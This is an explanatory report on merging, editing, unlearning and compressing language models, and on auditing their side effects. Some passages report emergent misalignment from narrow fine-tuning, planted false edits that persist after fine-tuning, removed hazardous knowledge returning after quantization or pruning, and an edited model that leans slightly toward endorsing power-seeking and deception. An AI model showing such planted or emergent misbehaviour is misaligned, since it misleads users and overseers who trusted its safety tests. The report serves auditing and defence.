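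Suppose the base model assigns two tokens equal probability, vector A alone makes the first three times as likely as the second, and vector B alone makes it twice as likely. The additive prediction for both vectors together is then six to one, or 86% for the first token. The formula uses the measured effect of each vector at its actual strength, so any error in the prediction comes from the interaction between them, which the second-order cross term approximates.

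The interaction ratio is R = I/M, where I is the average difference between the merged model's probabilities and the additive prediction, and M is the average difference between the merged model's probabilities and the base model's. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The averages cover 60 prompts and the 36 grid points that contain both vectors. Zhu and colleagues first rescaled all vectors to the same length, because a short vector keeps the model close to the base and may look additive for that reason alone.

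In the model with 1.5 billion weights, merging code with safety gave I = 0.0166 and M = 0.197 on code prompts, so R was about 8.5%. Merging code with mathematics gave an R of 2.5%, a contrast of 6.0 percentage points between the two merges. The contrast was 7.6 points on instruction prompts but only 0.1 on mathematics prompts, where an auditor would have seen no difference between the merges. On code prompts, the contrast also appeared in the Qwen model with seven billion weights (9.5 points), in Llama 3.1 (4.9) and in a small model trained with full fine-tuning instead of adapters (4.4).

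A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a bad merge. Two vectors trained for the same task with different seeds should conflict little, yet their ratio on code prompts was 9.3%, higher than for a code vector combined with a safety vector. Combining a code vector with a random direction of the same length gave at most 0.5%. The ratio seems to be higher when the tasks are more closely related, and the same-task figure may also be higher because two similar vectors combine into a longer step.

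### Eight predictions about unseen pairs

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether they could predict the ratios of new pairs. Before training adapters for summarization and translation, they wrote down a prediction that each would interact strongly with the adapters for safety and instructions and weakly with the one for mathematics. They could then compare each of the four pairs with high predictions to each of the two with low predictions, which made eight comparisons. After averaging over six kinds of prompt, all eight came out as predicted.

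This is weaker evidence than eight independent successes, because the pairs share adapters. Only 12 assignments of the labels were possible, so a perfect result would occur by chance with probability 1 in 12, or 0.083. The predictions were right for all eight comparisons on instruction, safety and summarization prompts, but for only four on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts. A developer could use such an ordering to decide which merges to test first, but not to skip a test.

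### The same questions in a different format

Most chat systems wrap a user's question in a template before passing it to the model. The adapters were trained with one such template, Alpaca. Zhu and colleagues gave the merged models 60 public code prompts in three formats: plain text, the Alpaca template, and ChatML, the Qwen models' chat template, which was not used in training the adapters. The researchers had predicted that both templates would shrink the contrast.

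| Prompts | Contrast between the merges (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, plain text | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.3 |
| Instructions, plain text | 11.1 | 8.3 to 13.9 |
| Safety, plain text | 4.0 | 1.2 to 6.9 |
| Code, plain text | 6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Same code prompts, training template | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Same code prompts, untrained chat template | 12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

The training template reduced the contrast to about a twentieth of its previous size, while the untrained template left it at least as large as before. Zhu (2026) explains in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* that the training template makes each adapter change the output far more strongly, so M rose about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction, I, did not shrink. With I constant at 0.002, for example, R (I divided by M) would fall from 8% to 0.6%.

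The effect also depends on the number of adapters. With six vectors instead of two, the same template raised the ratio from 0.003 to 0.82. The company has merged three adapters, so it would have to measure whether the template raises or lowers the ratio in its model.

Results from testing a merge only in its usual format may not hold in other formats. Testing that one format may be acceptable if every user reaches the model through that template. But a business customer might send plain text, or another program might use a different template, and the interaction between the merged task vectors could then be a much larger share of the model's response. The auditor should find out which formats the deployed system accepts and repeat the questions in each.

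The experiment does not show that the merged model gives worse answers to plain prompts. The ratio covers only the first token of the answer. Over whole reference answers, the contrast was 3.7 points on code prompts, and there was a small contrast of 1.9 points even on mathematics prompts. Zhu and colleagues also ran the models' programs to check how often they worked. The contrast was 4.1 points on one set of problems, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6, and close to zero on another. They recommend measuring interference with plain prompts and a second merge for comparison, and making ordinary task tests a separate condition for release.

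### Two checks on public adapters

Some apparent interference comes from faulty files. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon) examined public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some were made for a different version of the base model, with no warning to the user, and others barely changed the weights. Including these adapters inflated the measured interference by about 10 percentage points.

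They propose checking, before any merge, that the adapter's base version matches the model and that its change to the weights is not close to zero. The second check makes sense because LoRA training starts with the matrix B set to zero, so an adapter uploaded without proper training adds almost nothing. Such a file probably does little harm in a merge, but it can mislead a developer who counts it as a working safety or language adapter. Both checks need only the files and a record of each adapter's base version.

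The remaining adapters still interfered with each other. When four that had passed the checks were merged at full strength, the model's score fell by 10.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 18.3 points (about 30 of 164 problems) on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With a coefficient of 0.5, the merged model scored within a standard error of the unmerged one.

That recovery shows that the smaller merge did no detectable harm to these two abilities. It doesn't show that the adapters still worked on their intended tasks, since a coefficient of zero, which turns them off, would pass the same test perfectly. The search for the best coefficients gave the mathematics adapter −0.5, so subtracting it helped more than adding it. The developer therefore also has to test each adapter on its intended task at the chosen coefficient.

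In a repeat of the experiment with a Mistral model, two of four candidate adapters failed the checks, and the merging methods ranked in the same order on GSM8K. With only three adapters, the company can also build all eight combinations, from none to all three. If the full merge fails a test, the smaller combinations will show whether one adapter or a particular pair is responsible.

### Predicting collapse from the weights

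Building and testing every combination takes much more work as the number of adapters grows, so it would be useful to predict failures from the weights alone. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that merging often fails. They merged 25 random groups of eight public adapters for a Mistral model. In about two-thirds of the groups, the merged model lost more than 30% on its worst task, and only one group stayed within 10% of the specialist models.

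A single merge can harm some tasks much more than others. When Cao and colleagues averaged eight specialists based on a Qwen model with seven billion weights, accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%. On WNLI, a yes-or-no test of what a sentence implies, it fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the merged model must often have given the opposite answer or failed to answer in the required form. They conclude that the choice of tasks matters more than the merging method, but a poor method can still ruin a merge. With this model, the average loss was 63% for a method called DARE and 17% for simple averaging.

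Several studies have tried to predict such failures from the angle between task vectors or from how often their signs conflict. Cao and colleagues found that these measures barely correlated with collapse, while differences between the specialists' internal representations correlated strongly. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, also report that angles between adapters predict little. Their experiment is weak evidence, though, because the merged Llama models answered only about 0.5% of the test questions correctly, which left little for even a useful measure to predict.

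Combining many measures helps somewhat. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated 28 measures for 190 pairs of image models and fitted a weighted sum for each of five merging methods. The resulting scores correlated with the merged models' accuracy at 0.45 to 0.70, so they explained between a fifth and half of the variation. The most consistent signals came from gradients, which require a few example inputs as well as the weights. The useful measures differed between methods, and some predicted higher accuracy under one method but lower accuracy under another. An adapter therefore probably cannot be labelled safe to merge in general, although *Will it Merge?* (2026) treats mergeability as a trait of the individual update.

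Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, report a more successful prediction from weights alone. For each weight, they calculate how much the task vectors differ. If one specialist raises a weight by 3 and another lowers it by 1, the average change is 1 and the variance around it is 4. Their score for a merge is

c√(V/K),

where V is the average variance, K is the number of specialists and c is the merge coefficient. The calculation takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with seven billion weights.

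Of 22 merges, seven performed far below the base model and 15 did no significant harm. A threshold on the score flagged five of the seven bad merges and none of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges in advance and got 12 right. Five of the 14 were destructive, and the score identified three of them. Predicting that every merge would be harmless would have been right for nine.

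The two misses were serious. In one, merging a Qwen code model with its own instruction-tuned version lowered average performance from 68.1% to 39.3%, although the merge's score was only a tenth of the threshold. Two harmless merges scored higher, so any threshold low enough to flag this merge would have flagged them too. Four of the five bad merges that the score flagged involved a Qwen code specialist, and the fifth used a pair that the researchers had trained for the purpose. The threshold may therefore work less well on other model families.

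These results conflict less than they seem to. The measures that failed in Cao and colleagues' study are angles and ratios, which don't reflect how far the specialists have moved from the base model, whereas Lee and colleagues' score does. Lee and colleagues found that sign conflict was related to merge quality in the opposite direction from the one expected, but that the overall size of the changes separated good from bad merges about as well as the variance did. A very large change is a useful warning sign, but a merge can still be bad when the change is small.

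Zhu's experiments with collapsed merges support this reading. While each merged model ran, Zhu removed the part of its internal state at each layer that the separate vectors could not explain. This did not repair the collapsed models, so the damage came mainly from the effects of the large individual changes on their own. The interaction ratio also did not correctly rank four merging methods by how well they preserved behaviour, whereas comparing the merged model's internal states with those of the specialists did.

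Task vectors can merge well even when they are nearly perpendicular. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, merged two agents, one trained on a benchmark's easy tasks and the other on its medium tasks. Their vectors had cosines of only 0.06 to 0.10, and the merged agents did about as well as one trained on both sets together. But all of these agents completed only 12 to 16% of the 168 test tasks, so the experiment could have missed a large difference.

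An auditor who has example inputs can make better forecasts. Hidekel and Raviv calculate the response to a new vector at the model that will receive it. When they added 40% of one image task's vector to another task's model, their forecast correlated at 0.75 with the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.12 for the cosine between the vectors. For complete merges, their calculation from two points along the path misjudged accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points, depending on the merging method.

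It is also easier to act on a forecast of collapse than to repair the collapse fully. Lee and colleagues' repair method, PRISM, keeps only the largest changes on which the specialists agree and shrinks them. It raised one Qwen merge's average performance from 49.5% to 67.8%, about the level of the base model. The resulting update was only 2.2% as long as the plain average. Shrinking the plain average to that length gave 68.1%, so much of the repair comes from making the update very small. On hard mathematics problems, the repaired model scored 30.2%, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist.

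### Safety after a merge

Tests of mathematics and code cannot show whether a merged model still refuses harmful requests. Zhu et al. and Lee et al. both state that they did not measure safety behaviour and that a merged model needs separate safety tests.

Even so, the interaction ratios are a reason for caution. Among the nine pairs with a new summarization or translation adapter, the safety and translation pair had the highest average ratio, 16.6%, and its ratio reached 38.7% on summarization prompts. The ratio doesn't measure whether the model became more or less safe, but it shows that tests of the safety adapter alone would have predicted the merged model's behavior poorly.

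Scaling down the coefficients, the usual remedy for interference, could also weaken safety. If a developer halves every coefficient to protect general ability, the safety adapter is also applied at half strength. A long vector from another adapter could have a similar effect by dominating the sum. The developer should therefore repeat the safety tests whenever the coefficients change, even if the adapters stay the same.

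An adapter's subject doesn't reliably indicate its risk. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow field can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad examples from one field also shifted it towards misaligned answers in another. Testing an adapter only in its own field could miss such effects.

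Nadaf also spread a fixed number of bad examples across four fields. Training on the mixture produced more misalignment than expected from merging separate adapters and from the variety of the data. A developer who replaces several merged adapters with one jointly trained adapter therefore can't assume the earlier safety results still apply. This evidence comes from one model, and the main measure was how probable the model found prepared misaligned answers, not how it responded freely.

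Three ways of editing the weights after training did not remove the model's tendency to give misaligned answers. Blocking the relevant internal directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Someone who downloads a finished adapter can't intervene in its training, so they have to test for this tendency before merging it and again in the merged model. The tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary questions outside every adapter's field.

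## Experiments that combine different kinds of modification

When a model has edits, removals and compressed weights, one kind of change can undo another. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 combinations, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They paired methods of different kinds, using three for editing, three for removal and four for compression, and applied each pair in both orders.

The researchers edited the model with MEMIT, plain fine-tuning or a LoRA adapter trained on the new answers. Each run made 50 edits in one batch, and the scores are averages over ten random batches from ZsRE. To remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks, they used gradient ascent, gradient difference or RMU, then tested the model on 3,260 four-choice questions from WMDP. The unmodified model answered 58% correctly, and guessing would give 25%. To compress the model, they pruned it with Wanda or SparseGPT,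 or quantized it with GPTQ or AWQ.

### Order-free error and order sensitivity

Order-free error measures how far a pair of modifications falls short of a perfect score when the developer picks the better order:

order-free error = 1 − max[κᵢ(φⱼ∘φᵢ(f)), κᵢ(φᵢ∘φⱼ(f))].

The study's printed formula takes the minimum of the two scores, but its text describes the score from the better order, and the tables match the text. Order sensitivity is the absolute difference between the two scores. When compression strength varies, the researchers plot both scores against it and measure the area above the higher curve and the area between the curves.

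For example, MEMIT's edits succeeded 94.59% of the time when Wanda set a quarter of the weights to zero before the editing, and 70.11% of the time when it did so afterwards. The order-free error in the table uses the higher rate, so it is 1 − 0.9459, or 0.05. The lower rate would have given 0.30. The order sensitivity is the difference between the two rates, 0.9459 − 0.7011, or 0.24.

A developer needs both the order sensitivity and the order-free error, because a pair of modifications that fails in either order also has a low order sensitivity. Fine-tuning edits combined with gradient ascent had an order sensitivity of only 0.07, but their order-free error was 0.93, so hardly any edits worked.

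The 0.24 may be an anomaly. The same pair had an order sensitivity of 0.00 on a Mistral model, 0.01 on a Yi model and about 0.05 on the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. Even on the original Llama model, the gap nearly disappeared when Wanda removed 35% of the weights instead of 25%: the two orders had success rates of 85% and 86%. Heavier pruning should not preserve more edits, so something unusual probably happened at the 25% setting.

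### Compression before and after editing

Stronger compression gives more reliable evidence of damage. The table lists edit success, in percent, after pruning 45% of the weights with Wanda or quantizing them to four bits. Without compression, edit success was 99% for fine-tuning, 89% for MEMIT and 100% for LoRA.

| Editor | Edit, then Wanda | Wanda, then edit | Edit, then GPTQ | GPTQ, then edit | Edit, then AWQ | AWQ, then edit |
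|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 65 | 94 | 79 | 44 | 95 | 99 |
| MEMIT | 75 | 72 | 84 | 81 | 93 | 92 |
| LoRA | 37 | 74 | 58 | 21 | 91 | 100 |

Pruning an edited model destroyed many of the edits made by fine-tuning or LoRA. Far more survived when the pruning came first, probably because the editing method could then fit the new answers to the remaining weights. With GPTQ, it was better to edit first, because an edit to a quantized model goes through a second round of rounding, which did serious harm. AWQ preserved most edits in either order, and with eight bits per weight neither method did noticeable damage.

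So no order is best for all compression methods. If the company edits with MEMIT and quantizes last, it can expect to keep most of its edits, but the number it keeps might differ by nine in a hundred between AWQ and GPTQ. It should also keep the 16-bit model. When a new edit arrives after quantization, the engineers can add it to that copy and quantize again, so they never have to edit rounded weights.

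### Removals combined with other changes

Compressing a model first can also make knowledge harder to remove. RMU alone lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 58% to 29%. When the researchers quantized the model to four bits with GPTQ before applying RMU, accuracy fell only to 45%, compared with 27% when they applied RMU first. Pruning 45% of the weights with Wanda had a similar effect. Accuracy was 39% when they pruned before RMU and 29% when they pruned after it. With AWQ, the order made little difference.

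The interference between edits and removals depended heavily on the removal method. In the most extreme case, LoRA edits all succeeded when made after gradient ascent, but gradient ascent destroyed every edit made before it, for an order sensitivity of 1.0. With RMU, all LoRA edits succeeded in both orders, for an order sensitivity of 0.00. Most of this contrast comes from the damage that gradient ascent does on its own. It raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text beyond what the computer could represent, so the model could hardly have still given the edited answers.

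Gradient difference is a fairer test because the model still predicted text well after the removal. MEMIT's edits succeeded 93% of the time when made after the removal, but only 53% when made before it. A company that used gradient difference to remove a book could therefore lose many earlier edits unrelated to the book.

RMU and MEMIT worked well together, with edit success of at least 96% in both orders. RMU changed the third layer and MEMIT the fourth to eighth, which might have explained why they didn't interfere with each other. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested this by making both methods change the same layers, and order sensitivity stayed close to zero. They attribute the result to the precision of the two methods. However, the edited facts were general knowledge and the removed material concerned weapons and hacking, so the experiment doesn't cover a case in which the company edits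 a fact about an author and later removes that author's book.

### Why MMLU misses the damage

In these experiments, MMLU was a poor check on whether the modifications worked together. When fine-tuning edits were combined with 45% pruning by Wanda, the model scored 52% on MMLU in both orders, but edit success was 65% in one order and 94% in the other. With GPTQ and LoRA, MMLU scores were 58% and 57%, but edit success was 58% and 21%, respectively.

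This is unsurprising because 50 edited facts could all revert without changing the model's answer to any MMLU question. The test also only requires the model to choose among four answers. After gradient ascent, the model still scored 50%, down from 62%, although it could no longer predict ordinary text.

A developer who chooses between models by MMLU score may release one that kept its hazardous knowledge. Applying GPTQ before RMU produced a model that scored 58% on MMLU but still answered 45% of the hazardous questions. In the opposite order, the removal worked, but the MMLU score fell to 53%.

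MMLU can still reveal broad damage, but each modification also needs its own test. The study's locality score could not detect damage to unrelated facts because the unmodified model scored only 0.04 out of 1, which left almost no room for the score to fall.

### Three modifications in six orders

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also combined MEMIT, RMU and Wanda at 25% pruning, one method of each kind. They applied them in all six orders to the base version of Llama 3 and to the instruction-tuned version, which developers train further to follow requests. A good result is high edit success and accuracy near 25% on the hazardous questions.

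| Order | Base: edits | Base: hazardous questions | Instruction-tuned: edits | Instruction-tuned: hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune, remove, edit | 99.2% | 30.8% | 86.7% | 31.5% |
| Prune, edit, remove | 95.9% | 31.3% | 99.1% | 34.7% |
| Edit, prune, remove | 99.5% | 27.6% | 94.6% | 27.0% |
| Edit, remove, prune | 99.5% | 28.0% | 91.5% | 27.4% |
| Remove, prune, edit | 93.0% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 26.4% |
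| Remove, edit, prune | 94.7% | 28.2% | 74.8% | 26.3% |

No order ruined the model. Across the orders, MMLU scores varied by 2.5 points on the base model and 5.3 points on the instruction-tuned one, while edit success on the instruction-tuned model varied by 24 points. Part of that 24-point spread is doubtful. Edit success after pruning, editing and then removing was 99.1%, the same as after pruning and editing alone, and the scores on reworded questions also matched, so the researchers may not have measured the edits again after the removal. Without that result, the spread is about 20 points.

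They advise developers to compress the model first, remove hazardous knowledge second and edit facts last. Their results only weakly support this advice. In both models, editing first, then pruning and removing, led to higher edit success and lower accuracy on the hazardous questions, which is the goal of removal. The recommended order scored two to three points higher on MMLU. In the base model, it also did better on reworded questions about the edited facts, scoring 93.7% against 90.3%.

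The results for pairs also do not predict those for triples. On the base model, 70% of the edits still worked after MEMIT followed by Wanda, but 99.5% worked when RMU was added at the end. RMU removes hazardous knowledge, which has no obvious way of repairing edits about other subjects, so differences between runs probably explain much of the gap. A developer should therefore test the planned order on the actual model and repeat the test with other facts.

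Each of these experiments also applied only one batch of edits and at most one removal and one compression, whereas the company's engineers switched between edits, removals and adapters for two years. Models can work well through hundreds of successive edits before they break, and a trial with three changes could not reveal such a breakdown. The models were also small, with one to nine billion weights. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with up to 123 billion weights, but they compared editing with removal rather than applying both to the same model.

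### Do edits survive fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune an edited model for a new task. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to the edits in 254 configurations of models, editors and training methods. The fine-tuning usually used common-sense reasoning questions unrelated to the edited facts. The table gives the success rates of 100 ZsRE edits before and after that training.

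| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

LoRA training damaged the edits in all six cases. Training all weights hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but erased most of them in Llama 2, so a developer can't assume that a method that preserves edits in one model will preserve them in another. The subject of the training data also affected how well edits survived. The researchers made 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J and then trained it with DoRA, a relative of LoRA. The edits' success rate was 89.9% after training on common-sense questions and 75.6% after training on HotpotQA,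 a set of questions that require factual knowledge.

AlphaEdit usually lost more of its edits to fine-tuning than MEMIT did, although it damages less existing knowledge during editing. Cheng and colleagues suggest that both effects arise because AlphaEdit writes its changes in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without increasing its training error.

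Edited facts also seem more fragile than facts learned in original training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 original ones in GPT-2 XL and found that fine-tuning erased more of the edited facts. They excluded training texts related to the edits. Editing itself left about 80% of the original facts intact, and later fine-tuning barely changed that figure.

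When an edit fails after fine-tuning, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. In one example, an edit had changed the location of the engraver Laurent Cars's employer from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. A test that checked only for "Paris" would have missed the failure.

Some edits that failed at first worked after fine-tuning. MEMIT was supposed to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suspect that other edits had suppressed this one until fine-tuning weakened them. Such gains can hide losses in an average. If five of the company's 200 edits broke and five others began to work, the success rate would stay the same, so the engineers should record each edit's result.

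Cheng and colleagues propose measuring such losses with an edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. The idea is useful, but their figures are inconsistent. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, LoRA training lowered the success rate from 89.8% to 50.0%, so at least 44% of the successful edits must have failed by that measure, but they report a flip ratio of 25%. They probably defined success differently for the two measures.

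### Unwanted edits that persist

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove unwanted edits either. Someone could insert false statements into an open model before a company downloads it. If they used MEMIT on GPT-J, nearly all of the false statements would remain after the company fine-tuned every weight on reasoning questions.

Cheng and colleagues tried to remove edits by training only some of the layers. After 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, the model preferred the edited answer in 96% of cases. This fell to 66% after training only the edited layers and to 72% after training only the other layers. The unedited model had preferred the same answers in 20% of cases, which means that many of the edits still had an effect after training.

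They also report that training all layers left 98% of the edits in place, and conclude that training selected layers removes more. This comparison may rest on a mistake, because the all-layer figures for both 100 and 1,000 edits match those listed elsewhere in the study for GPT-2 XL. The main results for Llama 2 range from 48% to 66% after 100 edits.

A developer who wants to keep the edits can freeze some layers during fine-tuning, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In GPT-2 XL, Wen and Zhang edited a fact in an early layer and then fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48. The edited facts survived as well as the original ones. In the Llama 2 experiment, however, fine-tuning damaged the edits even though the edited layers were frozen. One possible reason is that the training also changed earlier layers, which altered the keys that reach the edited matrix. If so, the developer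 would need to freeze the edited layers and all the layers before them, which would somewhat limit what the model can learn.

### When removed knowledge returns

Later changes could also undo the company's removals, which would be more serious because a book or hazardous knowledge might return. In an experiment by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, gradient difference lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 58% to 26%. When the researchers then used LoRA to edit 50 unrelated facts, accuracy rose to 54%. The edits could not have taught the model about biological weapons or hacking, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights. The MMLU score also rose, from 52% to 59%, so anyone who checked only that score would have thought the edits had improved the model.

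They conclude that editing doesn't disturb removals, except those made by gradient ascent, but this result contradicts that. The effect seems to require a fairly forceful change. With MEMIT or gentle fine-tuning as the editor, accuracy rose only to 28% or 29%. After a removal with RMU, none of the three editors raised accuracy above 32%.

Pruning can also restore knowledge that unlearning removed. After unlearning with gradient difference, pruning 45% of the weights with Wanda raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 26% to 46%. A model pruned the same way without unlearning scored 50%, so the unlearning had lost most of its effect. When the same share of weights was pruned with SparseGPT instead, accuracy was 28%.

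In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), researchers removed news articles and the Harry Potter novels from language models with methods that also protected general ability. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but this rose to 83% after quantization to four bits. Quantization to eight bits did not undo the removals.

Rounding explains the difference. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Four-bit quantization rounds to multiples of 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If a removal changes a weight from 3 to 7, quantization erases the change. Eight-bit quantization rounds to multiples of about 1.56, so the two weights become 3.1 and 6.3 and remain different. Removal methods that protect general ability make small changes, which are the easiest to lose. Four-bit quantization may not erase all of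 them, because even a small change can move a weight across a rounding boundary.

Later results suggest that the problem depends on how the developer removes the text. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, used the same news articles and novels with Llama 2. They repeat the rounding argument, but the removed text did not return in their tests. The table compares the two studies on one removal method, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on material to keep. The score measures how closely the model's continuations of passages from the novels match the originals, and 100 means an exact copy.

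| Study | Original model | After removal | After removal and 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Catastrophic Failure* | 99.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Abitante and colleagues | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For their other methods that protected general ability, scores for remembered text and facts mostly fell or stayed about the same after quantization. This is weaker evidence of lasting removal than it seems, because several of those methods had removed little that quantization could restore. On the news articles, for example, the method in the table had lowered the score only from 56.9 to 49.0.

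Abitante and colleagues propose making removals with a LoRA adapter and merging it before quantization. This concentrates the change, so more of it survives the rounding. In their tests, this mainly benefited general usefulness. With one method, the four-bit model scored 58.1 on questions about material it should have kept, compared with 50.2 after ordinary removal.

Two other removal methods also held up fairly well under quantization. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit quantization raised the score for facts from the removed news articles by 9.4 points, to 28.8, which was still below the 35.4 of a quantized model retrained without the articles. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of removed knowledge with either four or eight bits, though four-bit quantization somewhat reduced general ability.

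The company quantized its assistant to four bits after all 12 removals, so tests of the 16-bit model can't establish that the books are gone from the model customers use. The engineers have to repeat all 12 removal tests on the 4-bit model. If a test fails, they need to strengthen that removal in the 16-bit model, quantize it again, and retest the edits as well, because a stronger removal changes more of the weights those edits depend on.

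## Tests of methods for auditing a modified model

Repeating earlier tests shows which edits and removals still hold, but it can't reveal changes that nobody wrote a test for, such as a new tone or a habit of bringing up an unrelated subject. To look for these, an auditor can compare the model's outputs, weights, or internal states from before and after the modifications.

### A pipeline that compares free answers

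Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that compares written answers and describes the differences in plain language. It works in six steps:

1. The auditor collects a large set of prompts and groups them by topic.
2. Both models answer the same prompts under the same settings.
3. For each group, a strong language model (GPT-5 in their case studies) reads 20 answers from each model and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ in content.
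4. A cheaper model acts as a blind judge. It sees the hypothesis and one answer to a prompt that played no part in step 3, and it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the old model.
5. A statistical test checks whether these scores separate the two models better than chance.
6. GPT-5 summarises the surviving hypotheses as a list of themes.

The held-out prompts in step 4 matter because a language model can always find some difference between two sets of 20 texts, and a hypothesis that fits only those texts won't help the judge with new ones. The AUC measures the judge's success. Here it is the chance that a random answer from the old model gets a higher score than a random answer from the new one, so guessing gives 0.5.

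Step 5 also has to allow for the number of hypotheses. With 135 of them and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass by luck even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i / 135.

That hypothesis and all those before it pass. If only one passes, its p-value must be below 0.00037, but if 41 pass, the 41st p-value can be as high as 0.015. The aim is to keep the expected share of false findings among those that pass at 5% or less.

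A hypothesis that passes helps tell the models apart, but it may not be true in every detail. Many hypotheses combine several differences in one long statement, and one clause may be the only part that distinguishes the models. The themes in step 6 have no statistical test of their own, so an auditor should read the hypotheses behind them.

### Recovery of planted behaviours

Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline could find a known change. They instructed a Gemini model to answer like someone with a particular trait, such as narcissism, Hindu belief or an interest in music, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They did this for 36 traits, with four runs each. They counted only hypotheses from prompts about the other 35 traits, so the pipeline had to detect the Hindu persona from answers about other topics, such as gun rights.

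The method recovered the trait from at least one group of prompts in every run. This criterion is lenient, because another language model judged the matches and one wrong judgment out of up to 35 could make a run count as a success. The average is more convincing, with 65% of the groups leading to a matching hypothesis. Opposition to LGBTQ rights was recognisable in only 10% of groups, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing this view.

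A persona set by an instruction affects nearly every answer, and the judge's average AUC was 0.94. The experiment therefore shows that the pipeline can correctly describe a large change, but a fact edit should be much harder to notice.

### Ten edits and a drift towards Albania

Pope and colleagues then made ten ROME edits, one after another, to a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. The facts came from the ZsRE dataset and were mostly obscure. One edit set the theatre director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, and another concerned the year a Soviet missile entered service. The edits worked by the usual measure, raising accuracy on the edited questions from 36% to 98%.

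A conventional test of the model's values found almost no change. The test used Persona, a set of 135 categories with 1,000 statements each, and measured the model's agreement with a statement by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of its answer. The average change across categories was about 0.015.

The pipeline used the same statements but let the models write freely. It also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia. On average over three runs, 41 of 135 hypotheses passed for Persona, 13 of 15 for TruthfulQA and 37 of 50 for BOLD.

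The edited model often turned an open prompt into a questionnaire with rating scales. It also drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR. For example, given the opening of a sentence about an actor, it might continue with an exile, a political prisoner or the winner of a human-rights award. The judge could use the hypothesis about political drift well on the prompts it came from (AUC 0.88) but hardly at all on others (0.56), so this drift depended on the prompt's subject.

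The edited model also seemed more willing to endorse seeking power and to justify deception. This finding would worry a developer most, but the effect is small. The published examples have AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.60, so given one answer from each model, the judge would rank them correctly about 58% to 60% of the time.

Pope and colleagues suggest that the political topics spilled over from edits such as the one about Tirana, and that the questionnaires came from the format of the ZsRE questions. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison covers only the model before and after all ten edits, so one edit may have caused most of the drift. Applying each edit to a fresh copy of the model would help settle this, as would repeating the experiment with ten facts about, say, Brazil.

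The number of findings also depends on the judge. For the edited model, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt set passed with Qwen as judge, 14 with Gemini and 17 with GPT-5-nano. Results from all three judges indicated that the edits changed the model less than a large retraining on reasoning examples did, but more than a removal did.

### A removal with few visible side effects

That removal was an attempt by other researchers to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama 2. No hypothesis passed for Persona, and on average fewer than one of 15 passed for TruthfulQA. This result is reassuring about the pipeline, which could easily have reported differences that did not exist, and suggests that the removal had little effect on the model's expressed values.

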